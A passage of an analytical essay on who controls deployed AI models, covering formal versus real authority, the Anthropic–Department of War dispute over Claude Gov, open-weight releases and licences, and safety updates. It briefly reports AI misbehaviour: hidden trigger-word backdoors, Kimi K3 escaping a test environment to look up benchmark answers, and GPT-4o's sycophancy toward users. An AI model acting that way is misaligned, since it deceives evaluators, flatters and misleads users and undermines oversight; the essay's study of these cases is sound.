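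Even an agreed test result would not show who was at fault. The developer chose the base model, whose size and initial alignment affect how far it may deteriorate. The deployer chose the training examples, and either company may have set the learning rate and the number of steps. Chance also plays a part, since three models became misaligned in only one of two runs. A penalty for bad results would therefore sometimes punish a careful company, and a good result would not prove that either company had been careful.

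The companies can more easily agree on a procedure, such as requiring the developer to save a checkpoint every five steps, run a named set of tests on each and deliver the latest one that passes. That would help with the first version of the tuned model. If the developer later retrained the base to remove the hacking ability, the hospital company's existing model would not change. Someone would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the new base, and the resulting model could have new faults.

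## Models run on a customer's own systems

If the hospital software company ran the model on its own servers, the licence might let the developer require a safety update, but the old version would keep running until the company replaced it.

Aghion and Tirole developed their distinction between formal authority (the right to decide) and real authority (effective control over the decision) in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose a project. Some projects are so bad that choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing, so each investigates. A superior who learns what the projects are worth picks the best one. A superior who learns nothing approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends, and the subordinate then has real authority without any formal right. The superior's expected benefit, before the cost of investigating,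 is

EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is the value of the right project, E and e are the chances that the superior and the subordinate become informed, and α is the chance that the subordinate's favourite project also suits the superior.

In this model, a closely supervised subordinate has less reason to investigate because he expects the superior to overrule him, so e falls as E rises. Giving him formal authority restores his initiative, but the superior must then accept choices that suit only the subordinate.

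A customer that runs a model itself has real authority over the installed copy because it controls the machines. It also has formal authority over whether to install the next version, but the supplier trained that version and knows it better, so the customer may approve whatever the supplier sends. The difference between real and formal authority became important in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Department of Defense until 2025) disputed who could decide what Claude was used for.

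### The dispute over Claude Gov

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 the Department started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail what followed.

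Anthropic's usage policy for the Department's work was looser than its commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With these limits in place, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

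That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and let the Department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not address the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

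In January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable but that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Department. He gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

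The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He made the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that they were "very close".

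The Department had used two laws that lead to different courts, so Anthropic brought two cases. The district court in California heard the case about a 2010 military procurement law, and the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) heard the case about the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In March the district court suspended the measures before it. In April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit declined to do the same because it did not want judges managing how the Department obtained AI during an active military conflict.

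### What Anthropic could do to an installed copy

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if Anthropic thought the Department had crossed one of the company's limits. He also described "drift", in which a model gets worse as its maker introduces new data, and a "black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He added that Anthropic had asked for an approval role in operational decisions, and that the company's conduct in the press had become increasingly hostile.

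On 27 August the district court found that the fears about interference and drift did not apply to the models in use. A deployed Claude model is static, so it cannot degrade or change on its own. Once Anthropic has supplied it to the Department or a main contractor, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the Department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a tool that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the tool cannot intervene. Anthropic can change the model only by training a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before the Department approves it. The usage policy was therefore "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

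These findings rest largely on declarations by Anthropic's own executives. The Department was well placed to contradict those declarations because the models ran on its systems, but it offered no evidence of a backdoor. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The supposed approval role came from a meeting in December 2025. Michael said Anthropic had told the Department that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two prohibitions. The court saw this as an offer to relax the policy and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any wider role. Michael's alarm is still understandable. Allowing exceptions by phone is less restrictive than a flat ban, but an officer would have to wait for a supplier's answer in the middle of an operation.

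Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

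Betley and colleagues' experiments with trigger words give the worry about hidden behaviour more technical support than the memo did. The Department did not discuss its own testing in its record or explain why that testing would not be enough. Any supplier's model could contain a hidden trigger, so this worry can't explain why the Department singled out Anthropic.

The government's remaining reason was that it no longer trusted Anthropic. In one filing, it said it feared that Anthropic would secretly change future models, whatever rights the government had under the contract. The district court pointed out that, by this reasoning, accepting the Department's terms would not have spared Anthropic the designation. It concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government in public. It also found that they had denied the company due process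 and exceeded their authority under the 2010 law. The Department remained free to choose another supplier.

### The next version

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. Anthropic admitted that it trains restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

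The district court examined one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, and gave it little weight. The agency was using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the episode shows that a restriction can operate without a contract or a kill switch. If Anthropic trains a model to refuse a task, the model can refuse it even on a server that Anthropic cannot reach, because the effect of the training is in the weights.

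The two courts also applied different definitions. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The 2018 law covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with the district court's conclusions under the narrower definition.

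Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". The courts' technical conclusions are compatible, because the district court found that Anthropic had no control over the installed copy and the D.C. Circuit relied on Anthropic's influence over the next version.

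| | Installed copy | Next version |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether it runs | The Department, with the company that hosts it | The Department, which can refuse to approve it |
| Who shapes its behaviour | Anthropic did so in training, but can no longer change it | Anthropic, until it delivers the model |
| What Anthropic can observe | Only the feedback the Department sends | Its own training and tests, plus the Department's feedback |
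| What the Department can check | Its answers in tests and in use | Its answers in tests before approval |
| How Anthropic can limit use | By contract, and through refusals already trained in | By contract, by training in new refusals, or by not supplying it |

The 2018 law allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. For instance, the Department might have tested each new version more thoroughly and kept the old one when it had doubts. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every main contractor. It also rejected the free-speech claim, on the grounds that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term and not for its views on regulation.

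Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and concluded that it refers to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

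Her warning is hard to dismiss, because every developer shapes its models through training. If that is enough to count as manipulation, the law covers every developer, and the Secretary decides which of them to use it against. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the broader view. The institute, which supported the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology, or to set conditions on access to it, can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. That is true, but this is the risk of depending on a supplier, which the Department could also reduce by buying from several.

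On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands.

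### How much trust a buyer needs

Aghion and Tirole's formula helps show what "trust" meant in this dispute. Suppose that the Department's tests tell it what it needs to know about a new version 60% of the time, and that Anthropic has that knowledge 90% of the time (all figures are invented). The Department then decides on its own knowledge in 60% of cases, follows Anthropic's recommendation in 36% (90% of the remaining 40%), and keeps the old version in the other 4%, where neither knows enough. The Department gets 94.2% of the possible benefit if Anthropic's preferred version suits it 95% of the time, but 78% if that version suits it only half the time.

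Better testing makes trust less important. If the Department's tests were informative 80% of the time, the same fall in agreement would reduce its benefit from 97.1% to 89%.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a bad recommendation at worst gives the superior no benefit, but a military buyer could suffer a loss. Suppose a good version would bring a benefit B and a bad one a loss L, and the supplier's recommendation is right for the buyer with probability α. An uninformed buyer should then accept the recommendation only if αB is greater than (1 − α)L. If α is 95%, it should refuse once the possible loss is more than 19 times the possible benefit, so a department that fears a disaster in battle could sensibly turn away a supplier that it expects to be right 95% of the time.

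But α also reflects faults that nobody intended. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the May hearing Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit any large language model, so only the risk of deliberate tampering could justify treating Anthropic differently. The district court found that the government had no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would sabotage its model.

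### What each side was bargaining for

An "all lawful uses" term would give the Department the residual control rights over use, since it could use the model in any way the law did not forbid. Anthropic's two prohibitions covered specific uses and, on paper, left every other unforeseen use to the Department.

Somebody would have to interpret the contract's exceptions. For example, a system that selects targets and fires unless an officer objects within ten seconds might or might not count as lethal autonomous warfare. Whoever settles such questions holds a residual right, even if the contract lists only two exceptions. The Department's complaints about the phone call and the Maduro operation make more sense as objections to Anthropic having this power than to the prohibitions alone.

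The contract would still have been incomplete with the "all lawful uses" term, which would have left the hard cases to the law. Amodei argued that the law on surveillance has gaps too. The buyer is also part of the government that writes and enforces much of the law, although Congress and the courts can restrain it.

A limit with no technical enforcement would still have had some value to Anthropic and been a nuisance to the Department, which may explain why the two sides fought so hard over the wording. The Department already had real authority over the installed copy, and Anthropic couldn't have seen a breach of the policy, let alone stopped one. But contractors had agreed to the policy too, and their lawyers might have refused to break it. A breach could also have leaked, and Anthropic could then have sued or declined to supply the next version.

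Both sides had also made relationship-specific investments. Anthropic had gone through the vetting and developed special models. The Department had tested Claude, and its contractors had built Claude into their products. Removing Claude was expected to take up to 180 days, and trade associations told the district court that their members would have to re-engineer the products they sold to the government.

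The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the D.C. Circuit that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This is a fear of hold-up, because the more the Department built around Claude, the more it would have to concede if Anthropic attached new conditions to a later version. Anthropic's record gives this fear little support, since the company had been loosening its terms for national security customers and had offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions. Still, a buyer who fears hold-up has good reason to find a second supplier early.

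### A buyer that can punish and a supplier with principles

An ordinary customer can take its business elsewhere if talks fail, but the Department could also damage Anthropic's business with others. The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

The power to designate a supplier strengthens the buyer's bargaining position. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract earns a supplier a profit of 50 and that a designation would cost it another 1,000. If the buyer can only walk away, the supplier will give up a restriction unless keeping it is worth more than 50. If the buyer can also designate the supplier, that threshold rises to 1,050.

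The threat can also discourage investment. In the earlier example of deployer control, the developer did 5 units of work and the surplus was 54.78. Suppose the developer now also loses 30% of the value of its work if talks fail, because a company that has done more for the government has more government business to lose. The developer's share of that value falls from 50% to 35%, so it does only 3.5 units of work, and the surplus falls to about 46.2. A fixed penalty would not change how much work the developer did after signing, but it might deter the developer from signing.

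Anthropic refused despite the threat. It told the district court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The ownership theory assumes that one party can pay the other to give up control, which may be impossible if the other values a restriction for its own sake. Aghion and Tirole's model allows for this, because each side gets private benefits from a decision, and money may not be able to replace them. But the refusal doesn't prove that Anthropic put principle before profit. It may also have expected to win in court, or feared losing staff and customers if it gave in.

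The theory also does little to explain why the talks failed when Michael's email suggests the two sides were close to a deal the day after the formal determination. Hart and Moore's later work on grievance may explain the failure better, since each side had complained about the other's public statements.

Punishing Anthropic could also have helped the government in its dealings with other companies. In a model with one buyer and one seller, the buyer gains nothing by harming the seller once talks have failed, but a buyer that negotiates with several AI developers can gain because the others will see the consequences of refusing. The district court found that officials set out to make a public example of Anthropic, and Henderson's warning about Anthropic's replacement describes the effect such an example would have.

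The two prohibitions would have protected people who had no part in the negotiations, including Americans whose data the government might collect and anyone an autonomous weapon might mistake for a target. A supplier that cares about harm to third parties can use a contract to protect them, but a supplier that seeks only profit would have little reason to. The America First Policy Institute objects that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. No voter chose Anthropic to set limits on the military, and a different supplier might use the same power for worse ends. The ownership theory cannot settle this disagreement because it does not consider effects on outsiders.

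## Open-weight models

Anthropic could not access the copy of Claude it had supplied to the Department, but it knew who had the model and could decline to supply the next one. A developer that publishes its weights gives up even that control. On 27 July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI put the weights of its model Kimi K3 on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Most people who download the weights never have to deal with Moonshot.

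### What a download transfers

Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can run it, examine its weights, retrain it and pass it on. Passing it on matters most for control, because every holder can become a supplier. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 count by Hugging Face of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. The count excludes versions that companies keep private and doesn't show how many of the published ones anybody uses.

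A developer that releases a model's weights keeps the training data, the model's name and the staff who can build a better version. It can also sell a hosted service, as Alibaba does for Qwen on its own cloud. People who have the weights can inspect them but cannot see the examples the model learned from, so they might miss a hidden trigger word like the ones Betley and colleagues trained into their models.

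A developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights. Deleting the file from Hugging Face stops downloads there but does not remove existing copies. The developer has no full list of holders, and a holder can rename a copy or retrain it until it is hard to recognise. Ending the licence stops only holders who comply with it. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter signed by companies in favour of such releases, concedes that published weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

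In the hospital case, the developer could publish a new version that cannot break into networks. The software company might install it, but anyone who wanted to attack hospitals would keep the old one.

### Release as a promise to buyers

Buyers can benefit because the release of a model's weights is permanent. A developer can raise its API prices, but not the price of a file its customers already have. Economists studied this kind of commitment in the 1980s, when chip makers licensed their designs to rivals so that customers would have a second source.

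*Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) considers a monopolist whose buyers fear hold-up once they have spent money adopting its product. Inviting competitors into the market makes the monopolist's promise of a reasonable price believable. It can then earn more than it would alone, provided the competition arrives late enough.

Suppose a deployer must spend 30 to adapt a model before learning its price. The adapted model is worth 50 a year to the deployer for two years and costs 10 a year to run. A sole supplier would charge 50 in both years, so the deployer would lose the 30 and therefore would not adapt the model. If the developer publishes the weights after the first year, competition between hosts lowers the second year's price to 10.

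| When other hosts can offer the model | Price in year one | Price in year two | Deployer's gain | Developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No sale | No sale | 0 | 0 |
| From year two | 50 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| From the start | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0 |

If price were the buyer's only worry, a contract that fixed it for two years would work as well. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) looks at quality, which is harder to write into a contract. A sole supplier can let quality slip once its customers depend on it, but two competing suppliers have a reason to keep quality up, so a firm may sell more by licensing its technology to a rival. With open weights, hosts can compete on speed and reliability as well as price. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven companies that were offering the model on the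 day of its release.

A second source also helps when the developer runs short of computing power. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot unveiled K3 and stopped accepting new subscriptions three days later because demand had overwhelmed its capacity. A week after that, anyone with enough hardware could run the model. Windsurf did not have that option when it could not find enough Claude capacity elsewhere.

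The promise covers only the version the developer has released. Hosts can compete to run that version, but they can't produce its successor. The promise is also worth less to a buyer who can't run the model and finds few hosts willing to run it. Meta's model runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, which is too little memory for K3 in its published form.

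The open letter, dated 24 July 2026, makes the second-sourcing argument without the economics. The signatories write that customers who invest in AI want to know that they will not become locked into one provider or lose the knowledge they build up. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that the letter had 235 signatories by early August, including Nvidia, Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI. Google had also signed by then, but Anthropic had not. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or applications and gain when models become cheap, so their support is weak evidence that releasing weights is profitable for the developers who train the models.

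### What the developer gives up

Qiu and colleagues describe the developer's loss with a simple formula. Its share of the revenue is

δ(1 − ω) + εω,

where ω measures openness from 0 to 1, δ is the share it could negotiate for a closed model, and ε is the value of the reputation it gains from an open one, as a fraction of revenue. If δ is 50% and ε is 10% (invented figures), opening the model fully cuts the developer's share from nearly 50% to 10%. Revenue would have to grow about fivefold to make up for this, although the developer also saves money because others pay to run the model. A developer that expects so small a share has less reason to improve the model, much like the developer in the earlier example whose work ended up in the deployer's copy.

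Meta changed course twice in 2026. It had let people download its Llama models through 2025. In April it launched Muse Spark in its own apps, with an API preview for selected partners but no downloadable weights, as Fortune (2026) reported. Deployers that had built products on Llama could keep running it but had no claim to the new model. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the Muse family would include new open models in future, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). In August Meta released a small open model, Muse Glimmer, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October.

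Zuckerberg's earlier public letters suggest two reasons for holding the weights back. In July 2024 he wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so giving Llama away cost it little. By 2026 Meta was offering its own API, which weakened that argument. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

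Meta's conduct fits both reasons. It gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, which suggests that the safety concern was real. But for about six months nobody else could host any version of Muse Spark, and Meta attached what it calls "limited commercial terms" to the open version. This resembles the middle row of the table, in which the developer earns money first and invites competition later. Moonshot waited only 11 days after launching K3 to release its weights.

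### Permissive and restrictive licences

A developer can try to recover some of its return through the licence. The Apache 2.0 licence on OpenAI's gpt-oss models imposes very few conditions. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* and Moonshot's licences impose more, particularly on large companies.

| Licence | Who may use the model commercially for free | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 (gpt-oss) | Anyone | Keep the licence and copyright notices when passing the model on |
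| Kimi K2 | Anyone | Display the name "Kimi K2" in products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Llama 3.2 | Companies with up to 700 million monthly users when Meta released that version | Follow Meta's acceptable-use policy; keep an attribution notice |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone except companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million in 12 months | Larger hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot |

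The Kimi K3 condition restricts second sourcing directly. Almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds the $20 million threshold, according to the newsletter Interconnected, which calls the figure "comically low". Another newsletter, Exploring ChatGPT, cites a Reuters report that Moonshot is seeking up to 30% of hosts' revenue in some agreements with them.

A fee of this size doesn't necessarily undo the commitment. In the two-year example, if hosts owed the developer 30% of what they charged, they would have to charge 14.3 in the second year to cover their costs of 10. The developer would collect 4.3, and the deployer would still be 5.7 better off.

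However, a developer that can refuse an agreement, or demand a larger share when it comes up for renewal, can hold up the host and, through the host, the deployer. The deployer may still run the model itself, which limits the damage. If a host charges the hospital software company $20,000 a month and running K3 in-house would cost $30,000 (both figures are invented), Moonshot could push the host's price up by half before the company took the work in-house. A company too small to run the model has no such ceiling on the price it could be charged.

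### Whether the restrictions bind anyone

A copyright licence has force because copying without permission would break the law. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that this works for AI models because, like McCabe, they argue that weights are largely outside copyright. If they are right, a holder needs no permission to copy the weights and loses nothing when the developer revokes permission.

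The developer could sue for breach of contract instead, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it, and someone who gets the weights from another holder may not have agreed to anything. Some American courts also refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright does not protect. Henderson and Lemley think courts would be less likely to enforce bans on building a competing model than bans on harmful use, because bans on competition can also conflict with antitrust law. Henderson and Lemley also think the federal statutes on computer intrusion and on bypassing copy protection offer developers limited help.

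Developers' behaviour supports the argument. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms, and the only enforcement they found was some suspended accounts. People had used open image generators to make sexual images of others without consent, which almost all the licences prohibit. San Francisco's city attorney sued operators of websites that offered to make such images, but the developers did not, although Henderson and Lemley point out that these companies can afford lawyers.

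The best precedent for the developers is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), in which a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence that came with a CD-ROM of telephone listings. The buyer had resold the listings online, and the court held him to the licence even though it assumed that copyright did not cover them. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, affects only the parties to it. A developer that makes people accept a licence before they download a model could rely on this ruling, at least in the states where that court's decisions apply. But the court added that the licence would not bind someone who found the disc in the street, and a person who gets a model from a stranger's website is in much the same position.

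In November 2025, two European courts ruled on copyright claims over works used to train AI models. The High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they had memorised. Neither court decided whether a developer owns its weights.

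A licence that might fail in court can still influence a large company, which would rather pay than test it there. Hosts also want to be on good terms with Moonshot when it releases its next model. Exploring ChatGPT reports that Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT company, has already disclosed a revenue-sharing arrangement. Control over future versions thus gives the developer some influence over how businesses use the current one. It doesn't help against a criminal who plans to break into a hospital's network, whom an acceptable-use policy is unlikely to deter. Henderson and Lemley would leave that problem to legislation, which applies whether or not someone accepted the terms.

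### Safety work before release

Under API access, a developer can launch a model with imperfect safeguards and repair them later, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If the developer releases the weights, any protection it wants in every copy has to be in the first one. A downloaded copy does not include the filters that run on the developer's servers. It keeps any training to refuse dangerous requests, but a holder can undo that with further training, and Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024 that nobody had a reliable way to prevent this. Excluding dangerous material from the training data may give longer-lasting protection, because a holder then has to supply what is missing.

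Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training text and simulated practice tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 that it launched on 23 October 2026, but kept the model's general coding skills. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that the model solved 81.0% of tasks on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the cuts, so it failed twice as often.

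K3.1 Pro was still far better at hacking than K3, which had scored 33.3% on the same test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over K3, and the cuts removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. One likely reason the cuts didn't remove more is that hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot was working hard to improve. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training on top (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*), so it probably kept much of what K3 already knew.

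Moonshot said it aimed to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its count, V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, solves 85.7% of the same tasks. The cuts brought K3.1 Pro from above that score to below it, so an attacker who already has V4.1-Flash may gain little from the new model. Under a relative standard like this, one careless release permanently raises the level of danger that every later developer can call normal, because nobody can withdraw an open model such as V4.1-Flash.

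Moonshot and the signatories of the open letter argue that open models also help defenders. Hospital technicians could use K3.1 Pro to look for flaws in old systems that security companies neglect. That is a real benefit, but if a hospital needs months to repair a flaw that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon, the attacker gains more from finding it.

Developers can learn more about a model before releasing its weights by offering it through an API first. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered a mandatory version of this, in which access would widen in stages as the developer evaluated the risks. Moonshot's trial of K3 lasted only 11 days. Constantin writes that K3 drew scrutiny in August, after the weights were out, for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Meta had hosted versions of Muse Spark for half a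 year, but it published the open weights before its full evaluation report, so outsiders could not examine the report in time to object.

Delaying the release of a model's weights costs the developer money, and much of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose, using invented figures, that six more months of API-only access would cost a developer 10 in lost adoption, and that there is a 5% chance that someone discovers a dangerous ability in that time. The harm would be 400 if the weights were already public and 20 if the developer could still block the ability. Waiting therefore prevents an expected harm of 19, which is more than the 10 it costs. But if only a quarter of the harm would fall on the developer, waiting saves it just 4.75, so it publishes at once.

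## Who can issue a safety update and who must install it

When a deployed model has a fault, somebody has to identify it, then make, test, distribute and install a fix. An update prevents harm only if all five steps happen, and more than one organisation may control them.

| Step | API access | Managed fine-tuning | Customer-run model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault | Developer, from monitoring and customers' reports | Developer for the base; deployer for its tuned version | Deployer, which may or may not tell the developer | Anyone, with no duty to tell the developer |
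| Make the fix | Developer | Developer for the base and filters; deployer decides whether to retrain | Developer for new weights; deployer for its own filters and prompts | Developer, or any holder with the skill |
| Test it | Developer; deployer too, if it has warning | Developer for the base; deployer for the tuned version | Developer, then the deployer before approval | Whoever made it, then each holder |
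| Distribute it | Developer | Developer | Developer, to one known customer | Whoever made it, to anyone who looks |
| Install it | Developer | Developer for filters; deployer for a retrained version | Deployer | Each holder |

How long a safety update takes depends on the kind of fix. Changing the model's standing instructions or the filters around it doesn't alter the weights, takes hours and is easy to reverse. A new model needs further training and a full round of tests, and each deployer then has to check the prompts it wrote for the old one. In the hospital case, removing the hacking ability from the weights would take much longer than blocking it with a filter.

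A deployer that runs the model itself can also act quickly. The software company could add its own filter or disconnect the programming tools without waiting for new weights. Careful holders of open weights can do the same.

### OpenAI's sycophancy update

In April 2025 OpenAI controlled all five steps when it had to fix a fault caused by one of its own updates. The update had made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

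OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

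OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The new version did well in automated tests before launch, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that decided whether to launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. Its safety tests had concentrated on malicious users, while this model was harming people who used it as intended. Sycophancy also went against OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025)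 that it was concerning for OpenAI to deploy a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about personality, reliability or deception block a launch even without firm measurements. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle, and it explained too little about them in the release notes. It promised to get better at announcing updates and explaining what they change.

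Central control let OpenAI remove the fault from every conversation within days, but it had also let the faulty update reach everyone within two days. A customer running its own copy could have tested the update first and refused it, as the Department of War can with a new version of Claude Gov. If the same update had been published as open weights, the developer could have stopped recommending it, but everyone who had installed it would have had to learn of the fault and restore the old version themselves.

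### Why a worthwhile fix may go uninstalled

Letting the deployer refuse an update is less attractive when the update is good. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix costs the developer 20 to make and the deployer 30 to test and install, and that it cuts expected third-party harm by 100. The developer bears 40% of that harm and the deployer 20%, through compensation and lost business, and the victims bear the rest.

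| | Harm avoided | Cost of the fix | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Deployer | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Outsiders | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 50 | 50 |

A developer that can impose the fix does so, because its benefit of 40 exceeds its cost of 20. A deployer that is free to refuse the fix refuses it, because its benefit of 20 is less than its cost of 30. The developer could pay the deployer to install it. The deployer would want at least 10 and the developer would pay up to 20, so a payment of 15 would leave each 5 better off. Their joint gain is only 10, though, and a legal dispute over who should pay could easily cost more than that. The outsiders would gain 40, but they take no part in the negotiation.

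A developer can pay one known customer to install a fix, but it can't do the same with thousands of unknown holders of open weights. If it offered 10 to anyone who installed the fix, people could download the model just to collect the money. A criminal could also take the money and keep the old copy.

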